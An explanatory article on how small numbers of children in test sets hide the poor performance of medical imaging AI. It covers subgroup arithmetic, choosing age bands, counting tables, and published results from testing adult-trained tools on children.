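# Testing medical imaging AI when children and other patient groups are few in the test set

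## What an overall score hides when one patient group is small

Medical imaging AI is software that analyzes a medical image, such as a chest radiograph or a CT scan, and returns a finding, which may be a score for how likely a disease is, a box around a suspected fracture, or the outline of an organ. Developers train a model on thousands of images labeled with the correct answer, then measure its performance on images not used in training. Hospitals and regulators rely on that measurement when they decide which patients the software suits. Most test sets consist overwhelmingly of images from adults, so a model can get a high overall score while its performance in two-year-olds remains largely unknown.

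### How a test works

Developers fit a model on training data, use tuning data to choose between a few candidate versions, and measure the chosen version's performance on test data. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, states in its glossary of AI terms that test data should be independent of the training and tuning data. Many papers call the tuning data a "validation set", a phrase the FDA avoids because its regulations give "validation" another meaning. Each test image also needs a reference standard, the answer treated as correct, which may come from a biopsy or the agreed reading of several radiologists.

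Most disease-finding models output a score, and somebody has to pick the decision threshold, the score above which the model calls a case positive. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the finding that the model flags, and specificity is the share of cases without the finding that it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, set the thresholds of their heart-size models to maximize the sum of sensitivity and specificity on a separate batch of images. This method is common, but their batch came mainly from adults, so the thresholds suited adults.

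The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is calculated without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random case with the finding scores higher than a random case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for comparing patient groups, note that AUROC does not depend on prevalence, the share of cases that have the finding, which makes it convenient for comparing groups with different amounts of disease. But it can also mislead. In their chest X-ray example, specificity for the label "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups while AUROC did not, because the same threshold fell at a different point on each group's curve. Similarly, even if AUROC were equal in children and adults, the threshold might not suit children.

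All these figures come from a sample, and another sample would have given slightly different ones. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values compatible with the result, and it narrows as the number of cases grows. It accounts only for chance variation in sampling the kind of patients tested, so an interval computed on ten thousand adults can be very narrow and still provide no information about children.

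### From the test set to other patients

Testing a model is meant to support a generalisation claim, that its measured performance will hold for patients outside the test set. This claim is weaker than it looks because sensitivity and specificity are not fixed properties of a model. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* illustrates this with the usual definition of sensitivity, "the proportion of people with the disease who test positive", which does not specify which people.

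Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test's measured accuracy depends on which patients are in the sample. Most diseases run along a continuum from clearly absent to clearly present, and tests err most on patients near the cut-off. The same test therefore appears less accurate in a sample with many borderline patients than in a sample of the plainly sick and the plainly well. In their invented example, a test for bacterial infection has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity when hospital patients are compared with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% and 92% in the general population. If one patient in ten has the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the hospital figures and 50% by the population figures, so a doctor who prescribes on the basis of the hospital study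 would be wrong far more often than expected.

*Machine learning for medical imaging* recommends that test data should match the target population, meaning the patients covered by the claim being made. Machine learning developers commonly set aside a random part of the training pool for testing, which reproduces the pool's mix of patients whether or not it matches the target population.

### Why children are not small adults on an image

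Some anatomy that is normal in children would be alarming in an adult. The thymus, an immune gland in the upper chest, appears on infants' radiographs as a triangular sail shape beside the heart, and it rarely shows after age eight, according to *Upfront Thoracic Magnetic Resonance Imaging for the Evaluation of Thymic Lesions*. Erdman and colleagues point out that children's hearts are also larger relative to the chest, so the proportion that signals an enlarged heart in an adult can be healthy in a toddler. Growth plates, the bands of cartilage near the ends of growing bones, look like dark lines on a radiograph, much as fractures do. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, the model marked normal growth plates as fractures of the thigh bone, with confidence scores above 0.73.

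Disease also differs in children. Their bones can buckle or bow where an adult's would snap, and *Artificial intelligence for radiological paediatric fracture assessment* lists this among the reasons emergency doctors miss fractures. Lesions can be tiny. In *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 1,067 of the 1,355 lung nodules in one set of CT scans from 59 children measured between 1 and 3 millimetres.

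Staff also image children differently from adults. *Current State and Future of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Interventional Radiology* describes how they keep radiation low, which makes images noisier, and often shorten MRI sequences to avoid sedation. Young children move and do not hold their breath when asked. These differences vary with age. A sixteen-year-old's chest is close to an adult's, unlike a newborn's, so "children" is itself a mixed group. Laborie and colleagues found that performance fell in 18 of 20 studies that applied adult-trained models to children, with the largest losses in those under two.

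### The overall score is a weighted average

A loss confined to children can all but disappear from an overall result, and the reason is arithmetic. Overall sensitivity is the number of findings detected divided by the number of findings present. Sort both numbers by patient group and the total becomes an average of the groups' own sensitivities, each weighted by that group's share of the positive cases:

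$$\text{overall sensitivity} = \sum_g \frac{P_g}{P} \times \text{sensitivity}_g$$

Here $P_g$ is the number of cases with the finding in group $g$, and $P$ is the number of such cases in the whole test set. Specificity works the same way, but with cases that lack the finding.

Each group's weight in the overall score is its share of the diseased patients, which can be far from its share of all patients. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, report results from cervical smear tests in 1,781 women. The smear caught 95% of the 282 diseased women who carried human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of cervical cancer, and 64% of the 73 diseased women who tested negative for it. Overall, it caught about 89% of the diseased women. Women without the virus made up 70% of everyone tested but only a fifth of the diseased, so their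 poor result lowers the overall figure only slightly.

The same thing happens with children in a hypothetical test set of 1,000 chest radiographs, 960 from adults and 40 from children. A quarter of the cases in each group have the finding.

| Group | Cases with the finding | Detected | Sensitivity | Cases without it | Left unflagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults (960) | 240 | 216 | 90% | 720 | 648 | 90% |
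| Children (40) | 10 | 6 | 60% | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| All (1,000) | 250 | 222 | 88.8% | 750 | 672 | 89.6% |

The model misses 40% of sick children but 10% of sick adults, and its false alarm rate in children is twice the adult rate. Yet overall sensitivity is 88.8%, only 1.2 percentage points below the adult figure, because children make up 4% of the positive cases (0.96 × 90% + 0.04 × 60% = 88.8%). Overall sensitivity would be 86.4% if the model missed every sick child and 90.4% if it found them all. Any group with 4% of the positive cases can change overall sensitivity by at most four percentage points.

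(Ten sick children are also too few to pin down the 60%, whose confidence interval is very wide. Reporting the children separately exposes the problem without settling its size.)

AUROC hides the model's performance on children even more. It averages over all pairs of one case with the finding and one without, and this test set has 250 × 750 = 187,500 such pairs. Only 10 × 30 = 300 of them, or 0.16%, compare a sick child with a healthy child, the comparison that matters to a children's hospital. Another 14,400 pairs mix a child with an adult, and errors in these pairs can offset each other. If the model scores all children too high, sick children will outrank healthy adults more often, which raises the AUROC, but healthy children will also outrank sick adults more often, which lowers it.

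Real models show gaps like this, and not only between age groups. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a hip fracture model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1%. When a radiologist sorted the fractures by type, sensitivity was 91.1% for the 81 cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the total. The paper also gives a worse example, a widely copied model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest radiographs. Its overall AUROC was 0.87, but 80% of the positive cases already had a chest drain in place, the tube that treats the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall score mostly reflected patients who had already been diagnosed, and the model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives an alert might save.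 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this example quite extreme, but the overall score alone would not have revealed it.

Released imaging data often leaves out patients' ages, even though hospitals record dates of birth. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), from Cincinnati Children's, reports that a research team at a US children's hospital reviewed more than 200 public imaging datasets and found no age information for a third of the images. Even when characteristics such as age are recorded, splitting results by them can miss differences in accuracy. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an algorithm that grouped 223,228 chest radiographs by how similar they looked to a model. Accuracy for an enlarged heart ranged from 0.61 to 0.90 across those groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded data. Splitting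 results by age is therefore a minimum, since a group such as "under 18" can contain a smaller group for which the model performs poorly.

### Few children in training and few in testing

When people say a model "lacks data on children," they may mean that too few children were in the training data or in the test data. Having too few in the training data can make the model worse at reading children's images. A shortage in the test data doesn't change the model, but it leaves people unable to tell how well the model reads those images.

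In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues isolated the effect of under-representing a group in training, using sex instead of age. They trained chest X-ray models on men only, on women only and on mixtures, keeping the number of images and of diseased cases equal, and then tested each model on men and women separately. Models did worse on the sex that was absent from training. Even when the minority sex made up a quarter of the training data, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data. The study could detect these differences because its test sets had plenty of both sexes. If they had included only a handful of women, the models that did worse on women would have looked fine.

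Having few training images from a group does not always make a model less accurate on that group, though. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of fixed size, raising one group's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. The chest X-ray result does not justify leaving children out of training data. Children make up under 1% of images in the collection used, according to figures in *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* (Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026), and an old adult's chest resembles a younger adult's far more than an infant's does. The result does show that counting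 a group's training images cannot replace testing the model on that group.

In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) offer a theoretical explanation for these mixed results. They split a model's expected error in a patient group into systematic error relative to the best possible prediction, variation due to the particular training sample, and error that would remain even with unlimited data and ideal modelling. More training cases can reduce the first two but not the third, which reflects how hard the group's images are to read. They point out that in the experiments of Larrazabal and colleagues, models trained only on women still did worse at finding pneumothorax in women than in men, perhaps because breast tissue obscures part of the chest. So the 60% in the invented example might come from too few children in the training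 data, or from smaller and fainter findings that no model could detect reliably.

A shortage of test cases belongs to none of those three parts, because it limits what people know about the error without changing the error itself. Adding 400 more children to the invented test set would not improve the model, but it would replace the 6 out of 10 with a figure reliable enough to act on. Adding the same 400 to the training data might improve the model, but the evidence would still rest on ten sick children. In practice, the two shortages tend to have the same source. Of the 512,608 public images with a known age in the Cincinnati Children's count, 6,026 showed children, and a developer who splits such a pool at random carries the shortage into both the training set and the test set.

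## Deciding which patients the claim covers and counting them

Whether 40 children in a test set of 1,000 are enough depends on what the testers want to claim. Before running the model, they write down which patients the claim covers, choose a criterion for "too few", and then count the patients.

### Writing the claim down first

In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should first identify the population and setting where people will use a model, then find test data that match. Researchers often test on whatever dataset is at hand instead. The paper concerns formulas that estimate a patient's risk, but the reasoning also applies to imaging. Its main example is T-MACS, which estimates the chance of a heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain. Researchers developed it in one Manchester hospital and tested it in others nearby, which is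 the evidence a Manchester hospital needs. A London hospital would need a new test, and results from Australia and New Zealand would be of little use to it. Because claims about the same model in different places need different evidence, Sperrin and colleagues object to calling any model "validated" without saying for whom. They call a mismatch between the patients a model was tested on and those it is meant for a "validation gap", and this gap is wide when a tool tested on adults is meant for children.

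A usable claim gives the ages, the setting, the type of image and the purpose. For example, a claim could say that the model flags wrist fractures on radiographs of children aged 2 to 17 who come to a general hospital's emergency department after an injury, so that the treating doctor looks again before sending the child home. Each detail excludes some patients, such as infants or children at a specialist bone clinic. No realistic test set could support the claim "works in children", because it covers every child. Many claims don't mention children at all. According to Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven't been tested in children*, half of the FDA authorizations for 876 AI devices made no reference to paediatric use.

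The claim has to be set before the results are known because age limits are easy to change afterwards. Suppose the wrist model misses many fractures in two- and three-year-olds. Raising the lower limit to 4 would improve the reported sensitivity and would be easy to justify. The new limit might be sensible, but some of those misses were due to chance, so choosing a limit that excludes them makes the model look more sensitive than it is. A claim about ages 4 to 17 would then need new test cases.

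### Where to split childhood

A claim about children also needs an age cutoff. Erdman and colleagues count patients aged 17 or younger as children. NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Annual Statistical Release 2024/25* (2025) groups patients by ages 0 to 14 and 15 to 44, so readers can't calculate the number of patients under 18 from its published table.

Even once the upper age limit is set, a single age group for everyone under 18 is too broad. *Current State and Future of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Interventional Radiology* describes patients ranging from premature newborns to severely overweight adolescents. Yet *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* reports that many AI systems treat paediatrics as one category.

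Three bands are a reasonable default:

- Under 2 years. Besides the large losses that Laborie and colleagues found at this age, the heart-size models from Cincinnati Children's raised the most false alarms here.
- 2 to 11 years. Growth plates are open, and the thymus fades from chest radiographs during these years.
- 12 to 17 years. Growth plates close and body size approaches an adult's.

The cut at age 2 has the best evidence, while the cut at 12 is closer to a convention, since puberty starts at different ages and usually earlier in girls. Some tasks may need different groups. For a bone tool, it might be better to group children by whether their growth plates have closed, and the test data for a newborn intensive care tool would need to include how early each baby was born.

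Each extra age band leaves fewer patients in each one. According to the review of interventional radiology, even "large" groups of children from several hospitals become small once researchers divide them by age, weight and disease. Splitting 40 children evenly into three bands puts about 13 in each, and if a quarter of them have the finding, that is three or four per band. It therefore makes sense to fix a few bands in advance but store each patient's exact age, in months for infants, so that somebody with more data can regroup the patients later.

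### Three yardsticks for "too few"

The general population is the most familiar comparison. PRB's *Highlights from the 2024 World Population Data Sheet* puts under-15s at 25% of people worldwide and 41% in sub-Saharan Africa. Under-18s make up about 30% of people worldwide and 22% in the United States.

Another possible comparison is with children's share of imaging examinations, usually given as 4% in the US. This is much lower than their share of the population because children need fewer scans. The first version of Erdman and colleagues' preprint on public datasets, from June 2025, compared children's share of the data, just under 1%, with their 22% share of the US population. The October version compared almost the same share with the 4% of examinations. Switching the comparison reduced the shortfall from more than twentyfold to about fourfold, with hardly any change in the data.

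The 4% figure comes from records of CT, MRI, ultrasound and nuclear medicine between 2000 and 2016, and excludes plain radiographs. Radiography and fluoroscopy (moving X-ray images) made up 51% of imaging examinations among Americans with employer insurance in 2021, according to *Decomposition of medical imaging spending growth between 2010 and 2021*, so the figure leaves out about half of all imaging. Children's share is also highest for X-rays. In NHS England's tables for 2024/25, under-15s had 8.7% of X-rays, 4.4% of ultrasound examinations, 3.8% of MRI scans and 0.9% of CT scans. A flat 4% would therefore be too lenient for an X-ray tool and too strict for a CT tool, at least in England.

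The remaining benchmark is the share of children among the patients the tool is meant for. This figure has to be worked out from the written claim and the records of the hospitals that will use the tool, because no published table gives it.

Applied to the invented test set of 1,000 chest radiographs, 40 of them from children, the yardsticks disagree completely:

| Yardstick | Children expected per 1,000 | Verdict on 40 |
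|---|---|---|
| World population (under 15) | 250 | About a sixth of what it should be |
| US examinations, excluding radiographs (under 18) | 40 | Exactly right |
| English X-rays (under 15) | 87 | Less than half |
| Tool for an adult lung clinic | 0 | None needed |
| Tool for an emergency department where one patient in five is a child | 200 | A fifth |
| Tool for a children's hospital | 1,000 | The other 960 images are irrelevant |

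A claim about a particular tool should be judged against the patients the tool is intended for. A group's share of the population is relevant to arguments about whom medical research serves. Its share of examinations helps show whether a general collection of images resembles hospital practice, but that share also reflects decisions about whom to scan. For example, doctors avoid CT in children to spare them radiation, and cancer screening adds many scans in older adults.

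None of the three shows whether a test has enough children, because precision depends on their number, not their share. If children make up 4% of the test set and a quarter of them are sick, a set of 1,000 has 10 sick children and a set of 20,000 has 200. Erdman and colleagues argue that matching the 4% doesn't achieve the goal of making tools that are safe for children, though it may look like a reasonable target.

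### How few children the public datasets hold

The largest count so far is in the final version of that preprint, published in *Nature Health* in April 2026 with Stanley Hua as first author. The preprint describes the method. The team first read 46 papers from a conference on deep learning for medical images to see where researchers get their data, and found that 37 used public datasets. It then searched the same kinds of sources: large collections, competitions, benchmarks and the 30 most-cited datasets. The team included a dataset if anyone could download it without the owner's approval. Where a dataset listed each patient's age, the team counted the children exactly. Otherwise it estimated the number from age bands, summary statistics or a description such as "adults only".

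AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*, a radiology news report, gives the final figures. The review covered 203 datasets, of which 135 had usable ages. The 6,026 children among 512,608 already mentioned come from those 135, and only five datasets were exclusively paediatric. (The summary from Cincinnati Children's describes these totals as images, but they are patients, and the third without ages is a third of the datasets.)

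Children's share of patients rose slightly, from 0.93% in the preprint to 1.18% in the final paper, though the reported figures of "under 1%" and "less than 2%" make it sound as if the share doubled. In October 2025 the team had 180 datasets, 117 of them with ages, and 4,558 children among 489,743 patients. The final review added a net total of about 22,900 patients, of whom about 1,470 (6%) were children, which raised the overall share.

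The children's share rose only to 1.1% when Erdman and colleagues removed the cancer datasets, which made up more than half of the total. They checked this because cancer is mostly a disease of older people and could have explained why the share was so low. Access rules are a more serious limitation. Owners guard children's data more strictly, and the requirement for free download excluded most of the paediatric cancer datasets in one major archive. The count therefore covers data that a researcher can easily download, but not the private hospital data that a company might use.

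The gap also depends on the type of image. Unlike the totals above, the ratios below are based on the number of images, not patients. Some ratios are rough because the team split a mixed dataset evenly between image types when it could not find the real proportions.

| Type of image | Adult images per child image, 2025 preprint | Adult images per child image, final paper | Children's share of images, final paper | Under-15s' share of examinations in England |
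|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 47 | 128 | 0.8% | 8.7% |
| MRI | 295 | 298 | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| CT | 302 | 317 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Ultrasound | 6 | 6 | 14% | 4.4% |

Compared with imaging practice in England, children are under-represented by a factor of about eleven in X-ray and MRI and by a factor of three in CT. They appear to be over-represented in ultrasound, but every child ultrasound image in the preprint came from a single dataset of heart scans, so a developer testing an abdominal ultrasound tool would find no abdominal images of children. Child images of the other types were also concentrated in single datasets. One set of radiographs for estimating bone age supplied 70% of the child X-rays, and one set of newborn brain scans supplied 77% of the child MRI images.

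A ratio that depends on a single dataset can change a lot when that dataset is added or removed. The X-ray ratio rose from 47 to 128 between the two versions, even though the overall share of children went up. Whatever the reason, removing the bone-age dataset from the preprint's count would alone have raised the ratio from 47 to about 157.

Public data for a particular task can include almost no images of children. Erdman and colleagues report in a blog post on the preprint that five of the almost 19,000 public MRI images suitable for training a model to diagnose disease came from children.

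### The counting table

A developer's own test set needs the same treatment in finer detail. The basic tool is a table with a row for each combination of age band, hospital and scanner, and with cases split by whether they have the finding. Here is one for the invented test set, plus 120 radiographs that arrived without ages:

| Age | Hospital | X-ray machine | Images with the finding | Images without it | Patients |
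|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | C | Portable | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 to 11 | C | Fixed | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| 12 to 17 | C | Fixed | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 18 and over | A | Fixed | 160 | 440 | 540 |
| 18 and over | B | Fixed | 80 | 280 | 330 |
| Not recorded | B | Fixed | 30 | 90 | 110 |

The first row has only two images for estimating sensitivity in infants, which is too few to support any claim about it. The row also shows that every infant had a portable X-ray and no older child did, so a poor result in infants might be due to the portable machines rather than age.

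The bigger problem is the hospital column. All the children come from hospital C and none of the adults do. The model found 90% of sick adults and 60% of sick children, but hospital C may also have different machines, sicker patients, or radiologists who label faint findings that others would ignore. Statistical adjustment cannot separate age from hospital here. A standard attempt would model $p$, the chance that the model detects a finding, like this:

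$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b \times \text{child} + c \times \text{hospital C}$$

The variable "child" is 1 for children and 0 for adults, and "hospital C" is 1 for images from that hospital and 0 for the rest. In this test set the two variables are equal for every image, so the data determine only the sum $b + c$. The left-hand side is about 2.2 at 90% and 0.4 at 60%, so the sum is about −1.8. The data fit equally well whether the model does worse on children ($b = -1.8$, $c = 0$) or on images from hospital C regardless of age ($b = 0$, $c = -1.8$). Adding ten thousand more children from hospital C would not separate the two effects, but adding some adults from C or some children from A would start to.

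This matters when explaining the gap or extending the claim to children elsewhere. If the claim covers only children at hospital C, it can be ignored, because the 60% is already an estimate for those children.

Real tests have the same flaw. In the heart-size experiment, Erdman and colleagues took all their child radiographs from one paediatric hospital in Vietnam and their adult ones from other hospitals in Vietnam, Spain and the United States, so their comparison of children with adults is also a comparison of hospitals. Their finding that errors rose as the children got younger is more reliable, because those children all came from the same hospital. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* notes that paediatric datasets tend to come from a few specialist hospitals in North America and Europe, so the problem is likely to be common.

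The table should also have a column for how the patients came to be in the dataset. The review by Laborie and colleagues includes a 2017 test on spine radiographs from 250 children. Doctors suspected low bone density in 80% of them, and the other 20% came from a spine clinic. An ordinary child who has had a fall may not resemble either group.

The table lists patients separately from images because one sick child can have several images. If the ten positive child images came from four children in intensive care, each with several radiographs, the test set would include only four sick children. Those ten images would carry less information than images of ten different children, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent would usually be too narrow. Counting patients also helps to catch a child whose images are in both the training set and the test set.

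### When ages are missing

The share of images showing children in the enlarged set of 1,120 is uncertain because one row, with 120 images, gives no ages. The share is 3.6% if all 120 show adults and 14.3% if they all show children. In the second case, the set has 40 positive child images instead of ten. Hospital B's records might narrow the range, for instance by showing that it doesn't treat children. Deleting the row and reporting 4% would hide this uncertainty.

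Patients' ages go missing from datasets for several reasons. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of guidelines for AI in medical imaging, notes that data preparation and anonymization often remove personal details such as age. Erdman and colleagues suggest that some dataset creators see age as unimportant, while others fear that it could help identify a patient. Ages also disappear when researchers build new datasets from old ones. Of the 16 repackaged datasets in the preprint, eight drew on sources that included ages, and all eight dropped them. MedSAM, a general model for outlining structures in medical images, was trained on 26 public datasets with almost 1.6 million pairs of images and outlines and no overall information on age. The team traced the original sources and estimated that they included 14 children among 8,508 patients.

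The age information left after anonymization is often too coarse to use. Hua, Heller and colleagues, in *Are children present in the public medical imaging datasets supporting AI development?*, sort age records into five levels: an age for each patient, an age band for each patient, summary statistics, a general description, and no age information. Only the first level is always enough to fill in the table above, whichever age bands are chosen. A band such as "0 to 20" mixes newborns with adults, and a dataset with a mean age of 58 could include several infants or none. The easiest remedy is to ask the hospital, before it anonymizes the images, for each patient's age at the time of the scan, in years or, for infants, in months. This age is far less identifying than a date of birth, and it may be impossible to recover after anonymization.

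## What happened when tools built for adults were tested on children

In a 2026 review covering work from January 2014 to June 2025, Laborie and colleagues looked for studies that applied models built for adults, without retraining, to images of patients under 21. They kept 20 studies from 5,642 abstracts. Ten of the studies tested commercial products. Nine of the 20 dealt with outlining organs or lesions, and the others with finding or classifying disease.

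### How much independent evidence there is

Performance fell in 18 of the 20 studies, but the 20 studies covered fewer than 20 separate groups of children. Laborie and colleagues count 16, because three research groups each published more than one test on the same patients. The details they list for each study suggest three more overlaps: two pneumonia studies used the same 5,856 radiographs from a hospital in Guangzhou, two organ-outlining studies used the same public collection of 359 CT scans, and two lung-outlining studies shared 161 radiographs. That leaves about 13 largely separate groups. Half of the 16 came from a single hospital, and some were very small, with 26 children in one study and 20 in another.

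The figure of 18 also depends on the adult results each study used for comparison. Many studies tested only children and took the adult figure from the vendor or an earlier paper. The reviewers count one pneumonia model's AUROC of 0.74 in children as a loss, but its adult results ranged from 0.7 to 1.0 depending on the dataset. A model that outlines brain structures scored higher in children aged 2 to 4 (Dice 0.82) than in adults (0.72 to 0.76), but the reviewers don't list it among their two exceptions.

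Results for a single product can also vary widely between tests. A program for measuring vertebrae found 36 to 41% of spinal fractures in a 2019 test on 50 children and 80% in a 2020 test on 420 children by some of the same researchers. In the second test, 90% of the children had brittle bone disease, and one radiologist, rather than three, supplied the reference answers.

Models tend to lose accuracy on images from any new hospital, even in adults. Part of a tool's drop in accuracy on children may therefore come from the change of hospital, not from age. The more convincing studies also test the tool on adults from new hospitals, or compare younger with older children at one hospital.

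### Chest radiographs

Lunit INSIGHT CXR is a commercial product intended for patients aged 19 or older. Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, tested it on 2,273 consecutive chest radiographs of patients up to 18, taken at a South Korean hospital between March and May 2021. The software scores eight kinds of abnormality and flags any above 15%, a threshold the vendor set for adults. Sensitivity was 67.2%, specificity 91.1% and accuracy 87.5%.

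The software was 87.5% accurate, but a paediatric radiologist found an abnormality on only 347 radiographs (15.3%). Software that never flagged anything would have been 84.7% accurate.

The researchers then removed cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) from the list of findings, since doctors judge heart size differently in small children, and accuracy rose to 89.5%. Next they looked at the ages of the children whose results were wrong, found that 81.5% were 2 or younger, and removed that age group too. Accuracy rose to 96.9%, close to the 97 to 99% that the vendor reports for adults. The paper gives no separate results for the youngest children, but its percentages allow an approximate reconstruction by subtraction:

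| Age (cardiomegaly left out) | Radiographs | With a finding | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 759 | about 215 | about 53% | about 84% | about 75% |
| 3 to 18 | 1,514 | about 132 | 86.4% | 97.9% | 96.9% |
| All | 2,273 | 347 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 89.5% |

The software missed nearly half of the abnormal radiographs in the youngest group. This group accounted for a third of all images but about 62% of the abnormal ones, which is why these misses lowered overall sensitivity so much.

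The 96.9% should be treated with some caution. The researchers chose the age limit after seeing where the errors were, and so few of the remaining images were abnormal that flagging no images at all would have given about 91%. The radiologist who supplied the reference answers also saw the software's output before deciding whether to accept it, and may have been swayed by it in doubtful cases.

The software's accuracy also depended on the type of abnormality. It found 98.5% of the 67 cases of pneumothorax but 63.9% of the 238 cases of consolidation, where fluid or pus fills part of the lung. But a larger follow-up at the hospital found a sensitivity for pneumothorax of only 50% in the youngest children. Fewer than one in eight of the software's cardiomegaly flags were correct. In an example shown by Shin and colleagues, it marked a four-month-old girl's normal thymus as consolidation and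 a nodule, with a score of 88%.

A second hospital has tested the same product line. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, used radiographs of 958 children aged 2 to 14 from Freiburg, Germany, 200 of whom had a relevant abnormality. They excluded children under 2 from the start, citing differences in anatomy and disease. One radiologist read the images, the team compared those readings with the original hospital reports, and two radiologists settled disagreements. The paper lists Lunit among its authors' affiliations but states that the company had no part in the study's design or analysis.

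The AUROC was 0.94, with a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 82.3% at the adult threshold. Performance again varied with age, mostly in the rate of false alarms. The software wrongly flagged 26% of healthy children aged 2 to 6 and about 10% of those aged 7 to 14, while sensitivity was nearly the same in both groups (88.1% and 86.2%).

The two studies agree about age, but their false alarm rates differ widely. Excluding heart size and other findings in the middle of the chest, sensitivity was 86.4% in South Korea for ages 3 to 18 and 87.7% in Freiburg for ages 2 to 14, while the false alarm rates were 2.1% and 15.2%. Both teams used the same threshold of 15%. The Freiburg children were younger on the whole, and they came to a tertiary hospital, which may see more complicated cases. The South Korean radiologist had access to the software's output, which could also have led them to accept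 some false alarms as real findings. The data aren't enough to separate these explanations, and another hospital couldn't safely assume either false alarm rate.

### Why healthy infants appear to have enlarged hearts

The heart-size experiment by Erdman and colleagues isolates one reason for false alarms. Radiologists judge heart size by the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. According to Shin and colleagues, a normal ratio is below 50% in adults and below 60% in newborns. A model trained only on adults has no examples from which to learn the newborn limit.

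The researchers trained the same kind of neural network separately on four adult collections, then tested each network on healthy adults and on healthy children aged 0 to 10. None of the children had an enlarged heart, so any enlarged heart the networks flagged in them was a false alarm. False alarms rose steadily as the children's age fell, whichever collection the network was trained on (the correlation between age and the false alarm rate, scaled within each model, was −0.93), but showed no consistent pattern by age in adults. In a blog post, Erdman and colleagues reported error rates as high as 50% at ages 0 to 1.

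The team also checked whether the lower contrast of children's low-dose images had caused the models' errors. Adjusting the children's images to match the contrast of the adult ones did not remove the false alarms in the youngest children.

The pattern appeared with all four training sets, which is good evidence that adult training alone can produce an age-related error. The experiment covers only one finding, chosen because its normal range changes with age, and doesn't show how many enlarged hearts the models would miss. The models were built for the experiment, so the 50% figure shouldn't be applied to any product on sale.

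Pneumonia has no such shifting limit, and performance seems to drop less. Laborie and colleagues report that a second pneumonia model had an AUROC of 0.82 on the Guangzhou radiographs, which are from children aged 1 to 5, compared with 0.95 in adults. Models trained on children have scored 0.91 to 0.99 on the same images, so most of the lost performance was achievable.

### Outlining organs

Some tools draw the outline of an organ, for example so that doctors can keep radiation away from it during cancer treatment. The Dice score compares the model's outline $A$ with an expert's outline $B$:

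$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Here $|A|$ is the volume inside the model's outline, $|B|$ the volume inside the expert's, and $|A \cap B|$ the volume they share.

The same edge error lowers the Dice score more for a small organ than for a large one. Suppose a model draws the edge of a spherical organ 1 mm inside the true edge all the way round. The Dice score is 0.96 if the organ's radius is 40 mm and 0.84 if it is 10 mm. Children's organs are smaller, so their Dice scores would be somewhat lower even if a tool traced edges exactly as well as it does in adults.

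The clearest age pattern comes from a 2015 study, summarized by Laborie and colleagues, of outlining lungs on radiographs. A method built for adults scored 0.95 in adults, 0.94 at ages 11 to 17, 0.83 at ages 2 to 10 and 0.37 in children under 2. Lungs are large organs, so this drop has little to do with the arithmetic above. An infant's lungs are more triangular than an adult's and sit above a higher diaphragm. After the researchers adapted the method to children's lung shapes, the score in children under 2 rose to 0.86.

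For CT, the most-tested tool is TotalSegmentator, a widely used program that outlines organs throughout the body. Chatterjee, Kanhere and colleagues (2024), in *Children Are Not Small Adults*, applied it to 300 abdominal scans of adults and 359 of children, both from outside the tool's own data. The mean Dice score was 0.81 in adults and 0.73 in children. Of the 11 organs tested, four had significantly lower scores in children:

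| Organ | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Left adrenal gland | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Right adrenal gland | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Duodenum | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Pancreas | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The average of 0.73 is therefore a poor guide to how well the tool outlines any particular organ. A doctor could probably use it to outline the liver in many children, but could not use it for the adrenal glands.

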